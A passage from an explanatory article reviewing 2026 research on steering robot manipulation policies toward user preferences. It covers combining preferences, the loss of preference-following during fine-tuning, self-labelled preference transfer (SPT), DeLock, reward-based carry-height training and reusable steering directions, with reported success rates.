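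More demonstrations improved results on new layouts, but success and satisfaction both stayed low when the task changed as well as the layout. About 2,250 demonstrations worked better when spread over five layouts than when concentrated on two. Adding demonstrations with no preference also helped, probably because they let the policy separate what the preference changes from what the task requires.

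Mixing in ordinary tasks lowered satisfaction on motion preferences, though. It was 66% for a policy that learned ordinary tasks and preferences together, compared with 85% for one trained on preferences alone. But the policy that learned both together completed 91% of the ordinary tasks, while one that learned ordinary tasks first and preferences afterwards completed only 52%. Mixed training also helped when the instruction only hinted at the preference. To hint that the robot should speed up, for example, an instruction might mention that guests would use the soup immediately. Satisfaction on such instructions was 70% with mixed training and 43% without it.

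### Combining and separating preferences

A user may want two things at once that the robot has only been trained on separately, such as moving slowly and staying away from the laptop. Li and colleagues trained a policy on each preference in a pair separately, then tested it on both together. It completed the task in 25% of runs, and satisfaction was also 25%, so every successful run fully satisfied both preferences. On the conditions it had been trained on, both scores were 58.3%.

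The policy failed to separate a preference from another it had been combined with in training. It trained on demonstrations of one preference alone and of both together, then had to follow the second alone. For example, it might see slow motions, and slow motions that also avoid the laptop, before a user asks it to avoid the laptop at normal speed. These demonstrations contain enough information to work out what the second preference adds, but the policy completed the task in 37.5% of runs and scored 0% on satisfaction.

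An old preference can also conflict with a new task. For example, a user who wanted the mug kept away from the laptop may now want the arm to wipe the laptop's lid. In the benchmark's tests of such conflicts, the policy did the task in 33% of runs, followed the preference in 29%, and did neither in the rest. The task takes priority in the benchmark, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the robot could notice the conflict and ask the user.

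### Losing the preference while learning the task

If the arm fails mainly because it can't do the new task well, the obvious remedy is to fine-tune its policy on demonstrations of that task, but this can erase the policy's response to the preference. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in simulated pick-and-place tasks. Each preference had two values, such as grasping an object low or high, and the instruction included the user's choice.

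The researchers first trained the policy on eight tasks with labelled preferences. On a new task, it followed the requested placement in 80% of runs and the requested grasp height in 88%. They then fine-tuned it on 100 demonstrations of the new task, half in each style, with instructions that didn't mention the style. After fine-tuning, it completed the task more reliably, but it followed the requested placement in only 52% of runs and the requested grasp height in 50%. A policy that ignores the request would score about 50%, because the tests request each style equally often.

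The cause is the missing label. Fine-tuning pairs both low and high grasps with the same instruction, so the policy learns that either is acceptable. Adding "grasp low" to the instruction afterwards makes little difference.

Ordinary instructions can lose their effect in the same way. In *Breaking Lock-In*, Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on 80 to 100 demonstrations per task, most of which covered only one object or place. After learning to put the right-hand cup in a box, for example, the policy tended to reach for that cup even when instructed to pick up the left one.

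The proposed remedy, DeLock, penalises changes to the image-processing part of the network during fine-tuning. At run time, it computes the motion for both the old and the new instruction and exaggerates the difference, using the same guidance formula as PrefPI. With DeLock, the policy followed changed instructions in 106 of 140 trials, compared with 12 for an earlier method, RETAIN. Without the guidance, it succeeded in 50 of the 60 trials that changed only the object but in none of the 80 that changed the place.

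The lock-in experiments changed where the arm should go or what it should pick up, not how it should move. DeLock might also help preserve a user's preference, but Huang and colleagues didn't test that.

### Labelling the new demonstrations automatically

Hong and colleagues restore the missing labels with a method called Self-Labeled Preference Transfer (SPT), which works as follows:

1. On the old tasks, one network learns both to act on a stated preference and to recognise the preference in a demonstration. For recognition, it receives three camera frames, the arm's position in each, and a question such as "Did the robot grasp the object low or high?"
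2. The system freezes a copy of the recogniser and uses it to label every demonstration of the new task.
3. The policy trains on those demonstrations, with the inferred preference added to each instruction.

Training in the first step minimises

L = L_act + 0.5 L_rec

where L_act is the error in the predicted actions and L_rec is the cross-entropy loss on the recogniser's answers. The recogniser doesn't run after adaptation, so the user's request adds no extra computation beyond a slightly longer instruction.

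The recogniser labelled 96.4% of the new demonstrations correctly across five kinds of preference. The table shows how different labels affected the policy. All rows start from the same policy, and the two figures in each cell are for placement and grasp height.

| Fine-tuning on the new task | Task success | Preference following |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67%, 85% | 80%, 88% |
| 100 demonstrations, no labels | 69%, 95% | 52%, 50% |
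| 100 demonstrations, shuffled labels | 66%, 92% | 50%, 55% |
| 100 demonstrations, SPT's own labels | 86%, 95% | 83%, 90% |
| 10 demonstrations, true labels | 81%, 91% | 75%, 86% |
| 100 demonstrations, true labels | 84%, 98% | 98%, 96% |

Shuffling the labels removed the benefit, which is good evidence that the benefit depends on labelling each demonstration with the style it shows. But ten demonstrations with true labels did almost as well as SPT with 100. If someone can spend a few minutes labelling ten demonstrations, the recogniser saves little work on a single new task. It would help a company that has to add many tasks more.

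On a real arm, SPT followed the requested preference in 37 of 40 trials, or 92.5%. A policy with ordinary fine-tuning did so in 21 of 40, or 52.5%. These trials covered two new tasks, with 20 trials per method on each:

- The arm learned to pass near an obstacle or far from it while carrying objects, and then had to do the same while pushing a bowl. SPT followed the request in all 20 trials, compared with 11 for ordinary fine-tuning.
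- It learned direct and rebounding shots in air hockey, and then had to play them in billiards. SPT followed the request in 17 trials, compared with 10.

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only forty trials, because the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. They are roughly 80% to 97% for SPT and 38% to 67% for ordinary fine-tuning. It is less clear how far the result extends to other household tasks, since it comes from only two pairs of tasks.

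In simulation, SPT also followed requests for two preferences at once, release height and placement, in 93.8% of runs, compared with 42.5% after fine-tuning without labels. The SPT policy had already seen all four combinations in training, which may explain why its success rate is much higher than the 25% that Li and colleagues found for combined preferences.

The method requires a fixed vocabulary, so a user can't ask for the arm to pass at a medium distance if the only options are near and far. It also requires the new demonstrations to contain the wanted behaviour. If the arm passes close to the laptop in every demonstration of wiping, correct labels won't provide an example of wiping at a distance.

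SPT doesn't infer what a particular user wants either. A robot using SPT could show the user a near path and a far one on the first task, store the user's choice as a single word, and add that word to later instructions.

### Training carry height with a reward

Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, come closer to reward-based adaptation. They trained a VLA to carry a bowl higher on two simulated tasks and tested it on eight others with the same objects and layout. The reward came from a formula that they wrote themselves, not from a user's answers. It measures the average height of the gripper while it carries an object:

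h = Σ d(t) z(t) / Σ d(t)

where z(t) is the height at time t and d(t) is how far the gripper moves horizontally in that step. If it travels 20 cm at a height of 10 cm and then 10 cm at a height of 25 cm, h is 15 cm. Holding the bowl still at 25 cm adds nothing, so the policy can't raise its score by pausing in the air.

The researchers froze the original weights and trained a low-rank correction with 8 to 384 parameters. They compared reinforcement learning with CMA-ES, the search method that CMA-ES-IG builds on. The goal for both was to keep success on the two training tasks above 90%. The table gives the results with 256 parameters.

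| Measure | Reinforcement learning | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Height gain, bowl to cabinet (trained) | 85 mm | 120 mm |
| Height gain, bowl to plate (trained) | 44 mm | 135 mm |
| Height gain, bowl to stove (not trained) | 55 mm | 74 mm |
| Task success, bowl to stove | 98% | 80% |
| Average success on all eight untrained tasks | 54% | 24% |

The preference therefore carried over to a third bowl task, but the policy became much less reliable on the other untrained tasks. Before training, it succeeded in 96% of runs on the eight untrained tasks. After training, average success on the seven tasks other than bowl-to-stove was about 48% with reinforcement learning and 16% with CMA-ES. The reward penalised failure only on the two training tasks, and nothing else in the training preserved performance on the others.

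When Tcheng and Zhu multiplied the reinforcement-learning correction by 0.6, success on the untrained tasks rose from 54% to 93%, recovering much of the loss, but the average height gain on the trained tasks fell from 65 mm to 32 mm. Changing the multiplier requires no retraining, whereas FDPP needs a new training run for each setting of its KL penalty. Choosing the multiplier still requires testing the policy on other tasks.

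The preference transferred only weakly to tasks with a wine bottle and tasks with several steps. The policy may have learned something closer to "carry a bowl higher" than "carry everything higher", and training on more varied objects might help. Each result comes from a single training run in simulation.

Even so, these conditions were favourable. The reward formula measured exactly what the researchers wanted, while a reward learned from comparisons would add errors. Reinforcement learning used 12,800 simulated attempts and CMA-ES used 61,440, far more than a real arm could make for one user. Adding the word "high" to the instruction raised the bowl by only about 2 mm on the trained tasks.

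### Reusing a steering command across scenes

A robot with a frozen policy could instead store the adjustment that produced the preferred motion and apply it again in a new scene. A November 2026 paper, *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, tests two kinds of adjustment. One changes the noise the policy starts from. The other adds learned directions to the policy's internal representation of the actions at every denoising step:

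new h = h + Σ α_k b_k

where h is the internal representation, each b_k is a fixed direction and α_k is its strength. The directions come from demonstrations without preference labels. Training makes each direction change the predicted motion in a similar way across scenes, and makes different directions have different effects. One might move the gripper up, for example, and another to the left.

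The researchers took 83 moments from 27 simulated tasks when π0.5 was heading for the wrong place, and fitted both learned directions and noise to redirect it. They then applied each adjustment unchanged to scenes from other tasks, which gave 6,616 pairs of old and new scenes. An adjustment counted as preserved if it shifted the predicted end of the motion by the same amount and in the same direction as before, to within 2 cm. The learned directions met this standard in 99.1% of pairs, and the fitted noise in 35.5%.

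The noise usually still pushed the gripper in roughly the right direction, but by the wrong amount. The effect of a particular noise depends heavily on the scene, so an adjustment fitted to one scene may move the gripper much more or much less in another. The researchers had selected moments where the learned directions worked in the original scene, which may have made those directions look somewhat better.

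These results cover only predicted motions, and a correct shift can still spoil a grasp or come at the wrong time during a full task. When the paper's method steered π0.5 through whole tasks, with a new target for each set of actions, success on 62 hard tasks rose from 5.3% to 20.6%. But on tasks where only the wording of the instruction had changed, which π0.5 already did well, steering lowered success from 96.4% to 84.1%.

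A stored shift also preserves a movement without the reason for it. On almost any task, moving the gripper 5 cm higher could satisfy a user who wants everything carried high. Moving it 5 cm to the left keeps it away from a laptop on the right, but brings it closer to the laptop if the laptop is on the left in the next scene.
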